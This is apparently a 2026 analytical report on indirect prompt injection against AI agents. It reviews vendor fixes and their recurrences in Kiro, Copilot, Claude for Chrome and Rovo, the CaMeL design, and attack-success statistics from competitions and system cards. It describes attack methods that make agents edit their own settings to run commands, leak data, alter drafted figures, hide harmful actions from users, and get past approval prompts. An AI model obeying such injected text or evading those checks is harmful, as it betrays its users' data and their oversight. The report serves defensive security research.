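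Agent data injection used known entrances (comments, reviews and code changes) and led to known outcomes (purchases and commands). Most of these attacks reopened old injection paths with a new method. A vendor that had trained its model to ignore commands in GitHub comments might have considered that path closed, although it was closed to only one kind of text. This supports the view that flaws are becoming harder to find more than the view that they are becoming rarer, because the simple attack had almost stopped working, at least in the simulated workplace, and researchers needed a new idea to succeed again.

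### What researchers test and publish

Researchers look for flaws in new and famous products. PromptArmor demonstrated the Claude Cowork attack within days of its launch, and Muse attracted three critical reports in its first eleven weeks. A new agent would probably show a cluster of early flaws even if it were safer than its predecessors, because its release brings attention as well as new code. Conversely, an old assistant that no longer makes news may look safe because nobody is testing it.

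A few people have a large influence on the record. Rehberger's work supplies 12 of the 36 cases that Brodt and colleagues analysed, and eight of the 36 date from August 2025. He turned to coding agents that summer, so part of the apparent shift in the field was one researcher changing subject. Many others who find flaws are companies that sell AI security. A striking attack on a well-known product is good advertising for them, and they have less reason to spend a month confirming that an obscure assistant is secure.

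Some conclusions hold despite this bias. One working attack is enough to show that a surface still has flaws, however the researcher chose the product. Published cases are much weaker evidence of how common flaws are. Suppose researchers test 30 products one year and break 15 of them, then test 60 the next year and break 15 again. They publish 15 attacks each year, although the share of products that fail has fallen from half to a quarter. Readers would need to know about the failed attempts to see the improvement, and researchers rarely publish those.

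Only a few published successes come with a count of the attempts. In August 2026 the security firm Adversa disclosed an attack that made Grok send a user's name, approximate location and conversation to an outside server. Its write-up gave no success rate, but the firm told The Hacker News that it had tried the attack 20 times since June and succeeded 40 per cent of the time. In another case, the 482nd attempt won $47,000 from Freysa, an AI agent that guarded a cryptocurrency wallet. That attacker typed to the agent directly, so the case isn't an indirect injection.

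Choi and colleagues also reported that their fake-button attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas gives the buttons on a page random labels that an attacker cannot predict. The other three web agents they name numbered their buttons in order. If the researchers had published only their successes, readers would not have learned that one vendor was already using a simple defence that the others could copy.

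## Evidence from vendors' fixes: whether they held

Vendors that announce a fix often don't make clear whether they blocked a single sentence or removed a whole injection path. They mostly respond to agent hijacking in five ways. They block known hostile text, retrain or replace the model, ask the user to approve risky actions, close the routes through which data could leak, or redesign the agent so that untrusted text cannot choose its actions.

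### What the common fixes leave open

Blocking known text is usually the quickest fix, but attackers can often get round it by rewording. Rehberger gives a small example in Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*. He had once got Microsoft 365 Copilot to reveal its confidential standing instructions by asking for them in German. When he tried again in 2026, Microsoft had blocked that request. Copilot also refused to list its tools, but it listed them when he asked for the names as part of an XML document.

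Retraining or replacing the model can defeat many wordings of an attack at once. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against attacks from GPT-Red, a model that keeps revising an injection until it works, and said that this made GPT-5.6 "much more robust". But the defence still depends on the model not following the injected instructions, so the vendor has made attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out. Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, has the same limitation. Ye and colleagues' experiments suggest why such marks are unreliable, since sounding like the user's text affected how the model treated a passage more than its label did.

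Approval requests for risky actions rely on the user, who may not see what the agent is about to do. Vendors let users switch the requests off, because an agent that stops at every step saves little work. The requests may also cover too few actions. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, reports in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that it responded to attacks on its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, by requiring approval for five commands, three from 17 July 2025 and two from 29 July. Such a list does not cover other commands that can do the same harm.

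Rehberger recommends preventing data theft by closing the channel through which an assistant can send data out. An assistant like Copilot has to read private data and outside text to be useful, so he considers the outgoing channel the only one of Willison's three conditions that a vendor can realistically control. He praises a method used by Google and OpenAI, whose agents open a web address on their own only if the company's search index already contains it. An address that an attacker has just made up to carry stolen text will not be in the index.

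Small leaks are still possible. An attacker who controls 1,024 pages already in the index can learn at most ten bits per visit from the agent's choice of page. A random 16-character password of letters and digits holds about 95 bits, so stealing it would take ten visits. A 5,000-character email, at eight bits per character, would take 4,000. The method therefore limits large-scale theft better than it protects a single password, and it does not prevent damage inside the user's own account or computer.

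### Separating data from control

The most thorough kind of fix lets untrusted text supply information but never choose an action. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the minutes of Tuesday's meeting to the address in Priya's latest email. CaMeL would handle the request as follows:

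1. A planning model reads the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds Priya's latest email, extracts an address, finds the minutes and sends them.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. The planning model never sees the email or the minutes.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the email to a second model that has no tools. This model must return a value of the expected type, in this case an email address.
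4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with the people who may see it. The address carries a label showing that it came from Priya's email, and the minutes carry a list of permitted readers.
5. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the labels against fixed security rules. If the address does not belong to a permitted reader, it blocks the message or asks the user.

A malicious sentence in Priya's email could still make the second model return the attacker's address, but the check in the last step would catch the wrong address. The sentence could not add a step to the program, such as a search for passwords.

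With this design, the agent completes fewer tasks. In its designers' tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. In Choi and colleagues' tests, the strictest version cut completed tasks by more than half. Some requests do not suit the design. If a user asks the agent to do whatever a manager's email says, the planning model cannot write the program, because it is not allowed to read the email.

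CaMeL also has two gaps that matter for the products below. It controls which actions the agent takes, but a hostile document can still cause the agent to write a false summary or draft. It trusts the user's request, so it would not help if an attacker could place text where the user normally types. None of the fixes described below used a design like CaMeL's.

### AWS Kiro

Rehberger tested Kiro, an AWS code editor with a built-in agent, on the day of its release, 15 July 2025. In Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro*, he describes two ways hostile text in a project could make the agent run commands on the developer's computer. Both worked because the agent could edit its own settings files without approval. One file listed the commands the agent could run without asking. The other listed the MCP servers Kiro should start and the command to start each one, so a new entry ran the attacker's code as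 soon as Kiro saved the file.

AWS released a fix on 1 August, 17 days after the report. The fix made Kiro ask for confirmation before such actions, but only in Supervised mode. AWS's notice mentions no new protection in the more independent Autopilot mode. It also describes the flaw as requiring local access to the computer, whereas Rehberger had said that a remote attacker needed only to control something that Kiro read.

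Seven months after Rehberger's report, two researchers showed that he was right about remote attackers. In *When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary*, Fishbein (2026) describes how she and Eran Segal hid instructions in a web page and asked Kiro to fetch it. Within one or two attempts, Kiro added an entry to its list of MCP servers and ran the attacker's code. It sometimes displayed a warning that its settings had changed, but loaded the new ones whatever the user answered. The researchers reported this on 11 February 2026, and AWS told them on 3 April that it had released a fix.

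The 2026 attack is nearly the same as the 2025 one, so it counts as a recurrence. In both, the agent read hostile text and edited the list of MCP servers, which made Kiro run a command. The text was in a source file in 2025 and on a web page in 2026, but Rehberger had already warned that it could arrive by other routes. The main difference is that Rehberger's 2025 attack apparently changed a list stored with the project, while Fishbein's 2026 attack changed one in the user's home folder.

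The cause of the recurrence is less certain. Fishbein ran at least some of her tests in Autopilot mode, the default for projects the user has marked as trusted. If she ran all of them in that mode, the attack used a gap that AWS had knowingly left open, but if she ran some in Supervised mode, the 2025 fix had failed in the only mode it was meant to cover.

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber (2026), in *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, describe a third version, dated 2 February 2026. Their injection made Kiro's agent write to another settings file, which lists tasks for the editor to run when someone opens the project. In version 0.11, AWS began requiring approval before the agent changes any of a group of files that can trigger commands. AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), published on 2 June, credits only this team. Fishbein wrote in July that Amazon had decided not to issue a CVE for her finding,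 while The Hacker News reported AWS as saying that CVE-2026-10591 covers it. Anyone counting CVE records would therefore find one Kiro flaw for the two paths, and none for 2025, because AWS issued no CVE that year.

The later fix is better than the earlier one because it protects a category of files. Fishbein confirmed that her attack failed on a version released after the later fix. Kiro has had other flaws since. AWS's *CVE-2026-18656 & CVE-2026-18657* (2026) reported in August that on Windows, Kiro could run a malicious program planted in a project folder when the user opened the folder. An attacker could use this new path without misleading the model.

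### Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business assistant

In autumn 2025, a few months after Microsoft finished fixing EchoLeak, Rehberger noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot could now display small web pages inside a chat. Microsoft had stripped ordinary images from these pages, but they could still load background pictures and fonts from outside. The list of approved domains should have stopped this, but it differed between Word, Excel and the other applications that contain Copilot, and it was more permissive for fonts than for images. Rehberger used a font to send out an email's contents.

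He reported the problem on 16 October 2025, and Microsoft fixed it 140 days later, on 5 March 2026. The path was new because the data leaked through a new feature, but the idea was hardly new. Microsoft had fixed a leak through images in Bing Chat in 2023 and was, by Rehberger's account, the first vendor to fix one.

The Word drafting flaw is the clearest case of a fix that did not last. Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, showed that invisible instructions in a Word document could make Copilot halve the financial figures in a report it was drafting. Copilot also copied the instructions into the new report, so anyone who later used that report as a source could spread them further. According to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*, he reported the flaw on 6 March 2026 and Microsoft made a change in early April that blocked his original wording, but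 a rephrased version still worked.

On 14 July Microsoft moved the feature to a newer model, GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy's attack worked again with modified instructions, this time on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained against GPT-Red. It still worked when he published on 28 July, after 144 days. *AI Worming through Word* (jmason.ie, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he credits Microsoft with making the attack harder each time, but says it did so by blocking "the specific payloads reported".

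Måløy doubts that any model can solve this, because it must read a document to judge whether the document is safe, and by then the text has already influenced it. A separate detector would have to be about as capable as the model it protects. His argument is strong against filters and retraining, but Microsoft could reduce the danger without judging the text. Copilot discards formatting before it reads a document, so white text on a white background reaches the model. Ordinary software could remove text that readers cannot see while the formatting is still there, although attackers would probably find other ways to hide it. Neither blocking the routes by which data leaves nor using CaMeL would solve the problem, because the false figures are in the draft that the user asked for.

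Måløy also found that hostile emails could mislead Copilot in Outlook, for example by changing the times of meetings in a daily summary. Microsoft fixed this, but the fix works only if the customer has switched on a setting that marks mail from outside the organisation. For other customers, the flaw may still be open even though it is publicly listed as fixed.

SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed on 15 June 2026, stole emails and files from Microsoft 365 Copilot after one click on a link. The link's address contained a prompt, which Copilot's enterprise search ran as if the user had typed it. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that Microsoft patched its servers in early June, so customers had nothing to install. SearchLeak was new to Microsoft 365 Copilot, but ten months earlier Varonis had told Microsoft about the same kind of link in the consumer version of Copilot.

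### Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant

Copilot Personal is a separate product with its own website. Varonis named its first attack on the product Reprompt because Copilot's safeguards failed when the injected text made it carry out a request twice. Particle.news' *Microsoft Fixes 'Reprompt' Flaw That Enabled One-Click Data Theft From Copilot Personal* dates the report to 31 August 2025 and the fix to Microsoft's regular January 2026 update, about 135 days later.

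Varonis had meanwhile found a second way to make a link run a prompt, which it reported in December 2025. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), the researchers kept asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. In its explanation, Copilot named an undocumented setting for the link and described how Microsoft had disabled it. The setting still worked. A model's account of its own history is weak evidence, but if this one was accurate, Microsoft had already tried to block this method and failed.

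With that setting, one click could make Copilot search the victim's connected Gmail account and send the results to an outside server. Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report. Varonis found CoSnitch before Microsoft had fixed Reprompt, so it is not strictly a recurrence. But Microsoft had both reports when it released the January fix, and took seven more months to close a nearly identical path.

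Attacks on Copilot's memory followed a similar course. In October 2025 Rehberger reported that an uploaded file could make Copilot Personal save false memories, and Microsoft told him in December that it had fixed this. The CoSnitch report, from the same month, included an attack that planted false memories through a web page instead of a file when the user asked for a summary. In June 2026 Måløy disclosed another memory attack that used a web page, and Microsoft fixed it for all customers.

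A redesign like CaMeL's would not have stopped SearchLeak, Reprompt or the link in CoSnitch, because each placed the attacker's text where the user's request belongs. A simpler remedy is for Copilot to show the prompt from a link and wait for the user to send it, as Copilot Personal already did when the undocumented setting was absent. A user might still send a hostile prompt without reading it, but clicking the link alone would no longer send it.

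### Repairs that covered part of a product

A vendor that protects each source of text separately can miss one, as Microsoft did in its Azure DevOps MCP server. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Microsoft had applied a guardrail called spotlighting to text from wikis and from pipelines, which build and test software automatically, but not to descriptions of proposed code changes. In Manifold Security's demonstration of the flaw, the hijacked agent copied confidential wiki pages from another project and posted them where the attacker could read them.

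Microsoft had never protected that entry point, so this is a new attack path rather than a recurrence. Extending spotlighting to the remaining tool would be routine, though the researchers note that spotlighting only makes injection harder and does not prevent it. Blocking outside links would not have helped, because the data left through an ordinary comment inside Azure DevOps. CaMeL probably would have helped, since a plan for reviewing one code change would not need to include reading another project's wiki.

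Anthropic's fix for its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, was partial in a different way. On 27 April 2026 the security firm LayerX reported that any other extension in the browser could send instructions to Claude, because Claude's extension trusted every program running on claude.ai. An attacker's extension could use this to read email or share private files. It could also get past requests for approval by repeatedly sending a generic yes until Claude accepted one.

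Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and would remove the faulty component. The update it released on 6 May instead kept the component and added approval requests. LayerX found that an attacker could avoid these by opening Claude in a mode that acts without asking for approval. Anthropic also limited outside programs to a fixed set of nine tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* summarises the criticism that this changed which requests a program could make without restricting which programs could make them.

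On 21 May Manifold Security reported that another extension could still fake a mouse click to start those nine tasks, which include reading the user's Gmail and changing sales records. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, the attack worked on the version of 7 July, eight releases later. Anthropic had closed the report because an internal one already covered the wider problem. In the default mode the user must still approve the task, so Anthropic had greatly reduced what an attacker could do. But the attack worked with all three Claude models that Manifold tried, which suggests that a better model would not have prevented it.

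Atlassian has closed the link that Varonis used to get into Rovo, but PromptArmor's attack through an uploaded file still worked on 5 August 2026. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* reports that the attack succeeded even when an organisation had switched off web search, because Rovo could still send data out by fetching web addresses with another tool.

### Which fixes lasted

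The table lists eleven fixes and what happened after each one, followed by three attack paths with no confirmed fix. A later attack counts as a recurrence if it used the same or a closely similar path in the same product.

| Product and flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days | Kind of fix | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro, settings files | 15 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 17 | Asking the user, in one mode | Yes, by February 2026 |
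| Kiro, list of MCP servers | 11 February 2026 | By 3 April 2026 | At most 51 | Asking the user, for a category of files | None reported |
| Copilot Personal, Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | January 2026 | About 135 | Unspecified patch | Arguable: CoSnitch |
| Copilot Personal, false memories from a file | October 2025 | December 2025 | About 50 | Probably filtering and retraining | Arguable: false memories from a web page |
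| Copilot Personal, CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 230 to 260 | Unspecified patch | None reported |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, web previews | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 | Closing the way out | None reported |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, SearchLeak | Before June 2026 | Early June 2026 | Unknown | Unspecified patch | None reported |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, Word drafting | 6 March 2026 | Early April 2026 | About 30 | Blocking known text | Yes, with new wording |
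| Microsoft 365 Copilot, Word drafting, reworded | After the April fix | 14 July 2026 | At most about 100 | Replacing the model | Yes, the next day |
| Claude for Chrome, commands from other extensions | 27 April 2026 | 6 May 2026, in part | 9 | Asking the user and limiting tasks | Yes, by 21 May 2026 |
| Rovo, prompt in a link | Before August 2026 | By August 2026 | Unknown | Unspecified | None reported |
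| Rovo, uploaded file | By August 2026 | Not confirmed | Unknown | None confirmed | Does not apply |
| Azure DevOps, code-change descriptions | By July 2026 | Not confirmed | Unknown | None confirmed | Does not apply |
| Claude for Chrome, faked clicks | 21 May 2026 | Still open on 7 July 2026 | More than 47 | None confirmed | Does not apply |

Encouragingly, five of the eleven fixes have no reported recurrence, and the repair of Copilot's web previews has lasted nine months. Meta's repairs to Muse may belong in this group, but they are only weeks old. AWS also released its first fix within 17 days and Anthropic within nine, far faster than the median of 96 to 119 days that Lbath and colleagues found for software in general. Both of these flaws recurred, however.

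Fixes that depended on the model recognising hostile text did worst. Måløy got past the first Word fix by rewording his attack and past the second within a day. In 2026 Rehberger found that Copilot consistently blocked a document he had used to steal memories through Microsoft's Edge browser, but blocking an old attack is little evidence of how it would handle new ones. Approval requests failed when they applied in only one mode or when an attacker could avoid them. AWS's second Kiro fix also relies on approval, but ordinary software enforces it for a defined group of files. That fix and the one that closed off Copilot's previews as a way to get data out are the best evidence that limits outside the model last longer, but they are only two cases.

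If flaws were becoming harder to find, each new attack on a repaired path should have taken noticeably more work, but the recurrences do not show that. Måløy needed a day to defeat a new model, Fishbein's attack on Kiro worked within two attempts, and Manifold's faked click took six lines of code. These researchers may have spent much longer preparing, and their published accounts do not record how many hours they spent.

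The sample cannot give a reliable recurrence rate. Four of the eleven fixes clearly failed, or 36 per cent. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 11 and 69 per cent, and counting the two arguable cases would raise the estimate to 55 per cent. The selection was far from random, because broken fixes are more likely to be reported than sound ones, which makes the rate look too high. But some failures may be missing from the count, because researchers may never have retested the fixes with no reported recurrence. About six months passed before anyone reported a way round Kiro's first fix, and CoSnitch's patch is less than four months old.

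A recurrence rate would also leave out flaws that vendors decline to fix. Kalendarov and colleagues reported that injected text could make Cursor's command-line agent plant a malicious program and later run it. Cursor closed the report after eight days, saying that such findings don't include a way to get the program onto the computer, although the agent itself had put it there. The flaw was still unfixed when the researchers published. A vendor that never attempts a fix would have no failed fixes, so it would look better on this measure than Microsoft, which tried twice to repair Word.

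## Evidence from controlled attack tests

Published cases show that a product has a flaw, but rarely how often an attack on it works. In a controlled test, the organisers choose the agents and the attacker's goals and count every attempt. This gives an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. A vendor can repeat the test on its next model to see whether the rate has fallen. The comparison is valid only if the attackers, the number of tries and the definition of success stay the same, but these often change between tests.

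### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that the security firm Gray Swan ran with several AI companies and government institutes. The 464 participants competed for shares of $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agents used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15 and operated a computer through its screen in eight. Participants controlled part of one email, file or web page that the agent would read. They had to make the agent carry out a specified harmful action and hide it from the user in its final answer. After removing exact duplicates, the researchers counted 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded.

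Every model failed some of the time. Attacks succeeded most often against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5 per cent, and least often against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5 per cent. The rates for two smaller Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, were 1.0 and 1.3 per cent, and the rate for Moonshot's Kimi K2 was 4.8 per cent. Participants saw the models under random names, so they could not pick targets by reputation. General ability explained little of the difference. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often.

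These rates exclude hijackings that were evident from the agent's answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and hid it in about half of those. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5, carried it out in 1 to 3 per cent of attempts. In other respects the rules favoured the attackers, who could read the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger.

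The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others to test whether attacks carried over between models. The attacks worked 53 per cent of the time on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL and 2.5 per cent on Opus 4.5. Attacks that had succeeded against a strong model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded against Opus 4.5. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker who finds a way past the best model can therefore expect to use it against many products.

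Successes rose in a nearly straight line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of attacks. The researchers counted each new wording as a separate success, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that participants kept finding new injection paths, which would be bad news. The number of scenarios in which a model failed gives a closer estimate of the number of paths. Opus 4.5 failed in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

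### Successive Claude models

Anthropic reports attack success rates in the system cards it publishes with new models, but it has changed the tests so often that the figures do not form one series. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7 per cent for a single strong attack, 33.6 per cent within ten attempts and 63 per cent within 100. In another test of the same model, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of a set of browser environments. The attacker succeeded 1 per cent of the time, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes as a meaningful risk.

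VentureBeat reported that 200 attempts to attack the next model, Opus 4.6, in a coding environment all failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, however, the first attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases. In coding, the attack success rate rose from zero for Opus 4.6 to between 7 and 17 per cent for Opus 4.8. The increase more likely reflects a stronger attacker than a weaker model, because Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its successes.

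The safest comparisons are therefore between models that Anthropic tested together. The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, with extended thinking on and no safeguards outside the model. The percentages in the first three rows are shares of attempts, and the brackets show the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
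|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) |
| Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) |
| Browser use, 10 attempts per scenario | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 29.7% (71 of 129) | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Chance of success within 15 attempts, Gray Swan benchmark | 5.5% | 2.6% | 5.9% | 2.0% |

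Opus 5 is harder to hijack than Opus 4.8 in every test, usually by a wide margin. The coding result may overstate the improvement, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier models before using it on the newest ones. If Opus 4.8 was one of those earlier models, the attacks were better suited to it than to Opus 5.

A model that resists attacks well on one surface may not do so on another. When it released Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark, but that professional attackers in the browser test hijacked it almost as often as they hijacked Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 did best in the browser test but worst on the benchmark.

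Averages also hide weak spots. In the computer-use test, 0.54 per cent of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, and all of them were in one of the 14 scenarios. About one in 13 of the 200 attempts on that scenario succeeded. The coding successes were clustered too. If every attempt had the same independent 0.56 per cent chance of success, 200 attempts on each of the 40 scenarios would break about 27 of them, but Opus 5 failed in only 13.

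The benchmark in the last row is new. Starting with Sonnet 5, Anthropic stopped reporting results on the previous one because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The replacement has 1,130 attacks from a later round of the public competition, covering 28 new scenarios. The organisers chose attacks that worked on many models, so the test is harder than a random sample of attempts would be. Anthropic also tested for prompt injection in Mythos 5.1 and in its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, announced on 9 November.

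Comparing results across companies is even harder. Gray Swan used Shade to attack another developer's model at that developer's request, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that Shade was trained with Claude models as targets. A low attack success rate for a different company's model might therefore mean only that the attacks did not suit it.

### GPT-Red and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained by self-play, in which two sides improve by competing. GPT-Red controls some of what an agent reads, such as a file or part of a web page, and earns a reward when its injection works. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the injection and finishing the user's task. As they improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks to keep earning rewards. OpenAI used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and had used weaker versions to train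 each earlier model since GPT-5.3.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red hijacked GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of scenarios on a copy of the public competition's environment, compared with 13 per cent for human attackers. If the human figure comes from the competition itself, the gap is partly due to people having less time to attack GPT-5.1, which joined only for the last wave. Even so, Dziemian and colleagues' view that their rates are an upper bound on single-turn attacks holds only for attackers about as skilled as the participants.

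By OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's most capable version, is far more robust than its predecessors. On the company's hardest benchmark of direct injections, it failed a sixth as often as the best production model of four months earlier. Only 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against it. One family of attacks, which imitates the model's own reasoning, had worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time and now works less than 10 per cent of the time. That kind of attack also had the highest success rate of the 27 techniques in the public competition, so OpenAI was training against something attackers used. The Decoder noted that about 3.8 per cent of "stronger" injections still succeeded.

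The improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol nearly disappears on a test that OpenAI did not design alone. On the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's system card, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 20.8 per cent chance of hijacking GPT-5.5 and a 20.0 per cent chance of hijacking Sol. A single attempt on Sol worked 3.1 per cent of the time, more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5.

OpenAI's best figures are for direct injections, while the Gray Swan attacks are indirect, like most attacks on a user's agent. Training against one attacker may also teach a model to resist that attacker's methods more than injections in general. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, competes with OpenAI. However, OpenAI was one of the developers that helped build the earlier competition, and some Claude models did worse than others on the same benchmark.

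### Google's Gemini

Google's figures are the hardest to track over time. VentureBeat found that the Gemini 3 model card gave relative improvements without absolute attack success rates. A halved rate could mean a fall from 40 to 20 per cent or from 2 to 1 per cent.

The public competition gives a better comparison. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their 2,679 successful attacks, 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is slightly unfair to the older model, because participants had designed some of the attacks against it. There could be at most 369 of these, nine for each scenario. Even if all of them worked again on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none worked on Gemini 3 Pro, the success rates for the remaining attacks would be 36 per cent and 19 per cent. Known attacks therefore succeed at most about half as often against Google's newer model.

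Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the newer benchmark is not directly comparable with the scores of models that attackers had not yet seen, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the targets in the round that supplied the benchmark.

### No successes in 720 attempts

Trajectory Labs, a firm hired by Anthropic, attacked several models 720 times each, with ten attempts in each of 72 scenarios. The Claude models ran in auto mode, in which automated checks replace the user's approval of each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5. Forty-two attempts (5.83 per cent) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran in OpenAI's Codex with a similar automated reviewer.

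A zero in a test does not mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no successes in n attempts is

(1 − p)^n

If attacks succeed at a rate of 3/n, there is about a 5 per cent chance that n independent attempts will all fail. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no successes in 720 independent attempts, the test therefore rules out success rates above about 0.4 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

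But ten runs of the same scenario are not ten separate pieces of evidence. The agent sees the same text and the same task each time, so if it resists once it will probably resist again. If the repeats add nothing, there are only 72 independent results and the upper limit rises to about 4 per cent. The truth lies between these extremes. With a correlation of r between runs of the same scenario, the 720 attempts are worth about

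720 / (1 + 9r)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.5 would make them worth 131, for a limit of 2.3 per cent. Since all of Shade's successes against Opus 5 in computer use came from one scenario, a limit nearer 4 per cent is the safer assumption.

If an attacker posted one hostile page and 10,000 agents read it, a hijacking rate of 0.4 per cent would mean 40 hijackings and a rate of 4 per cent would mean 400. The test result is consistent with either number, and also with zero.

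Both limits apply only to attacks like those in the set. Trajectory Labs developed its attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and did not revise them for the models it was testing. The zero is also weak evidence about auto mode, because even with the checks switched off, only 0.09 per cent of attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded on average, which is about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. Anthropic's browser test is more informative about auto mode, which reduced the success rate against Opus 4.8 from 31.5 to 0.08 per cent, and against Mythos 5 from 29.7 per cent to zero. But if the professional attackers wrote those injections with auto mode off, none was designed to evade it.

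In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, an outside researcher reported getting past auto mode in 10 of 15 runs, according to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*. Willison (2026) accepted in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that this was not a classic prompt injection. The two results are compatible because test results apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

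### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Trajectory Labs did not revise its attacks while testing them on Opus 5, whereas an adaptive attacker would have changed each attempt after seeing the previous one fail. Dziemian and colleagues summarise *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, as showing that adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose designers had reported attack success rates of zero. Anthropic cites the same paper when it warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security.

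*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same gap a year later when it tested SecOPD, a training method that had made models almost immune to fixed attacks in earlier work. It used two automated searches that rewrote an injection up to about 250 times for each task. One search followed several lines of rewriting at once, dropping the weakest, and hijacked a SecOPD-trained model in 15 per cent of tasks. The other built new injections from its most promising earlier ones and succeeded in 30 per cent. Without that training, the same searches hijacked the model in 40 and 70 per cent of tasks respectively, so SecOPD helped, but by much less than the fixed tests had suggested.

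He and colleagues also looked at how developers use the attacks they find. Many, like OpenAI, run an automated attacker against a model, keep the injections that work and train the model to resist them. To test whether an attacker that finds more injections produces a stronger defence, the researchers compared two published tools on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, using 560 practice tasks. RL-Hammer broke 33 per cent of the tasks and collected 4,282 working attacks, while PISmith broke 69 per cent and collected 7,132.

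The larger collection produced the weaker defence. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that neither had seen. Under whichever attack worked best, the copy trained on 7,132 attacks failed in 47.5 per cent of tasks, and the copy trained on 4,282 failed in 27.5 per cent. He and colleagues' explanation is that a tool that finds one working trick keeps rewording it, because every success earns the same reward. Training on thousands of versions of one trick teaches the model little about any other. This is the same mistake as counting wordings instead of injection paths, but here it weakens the defence as well as the statistics.

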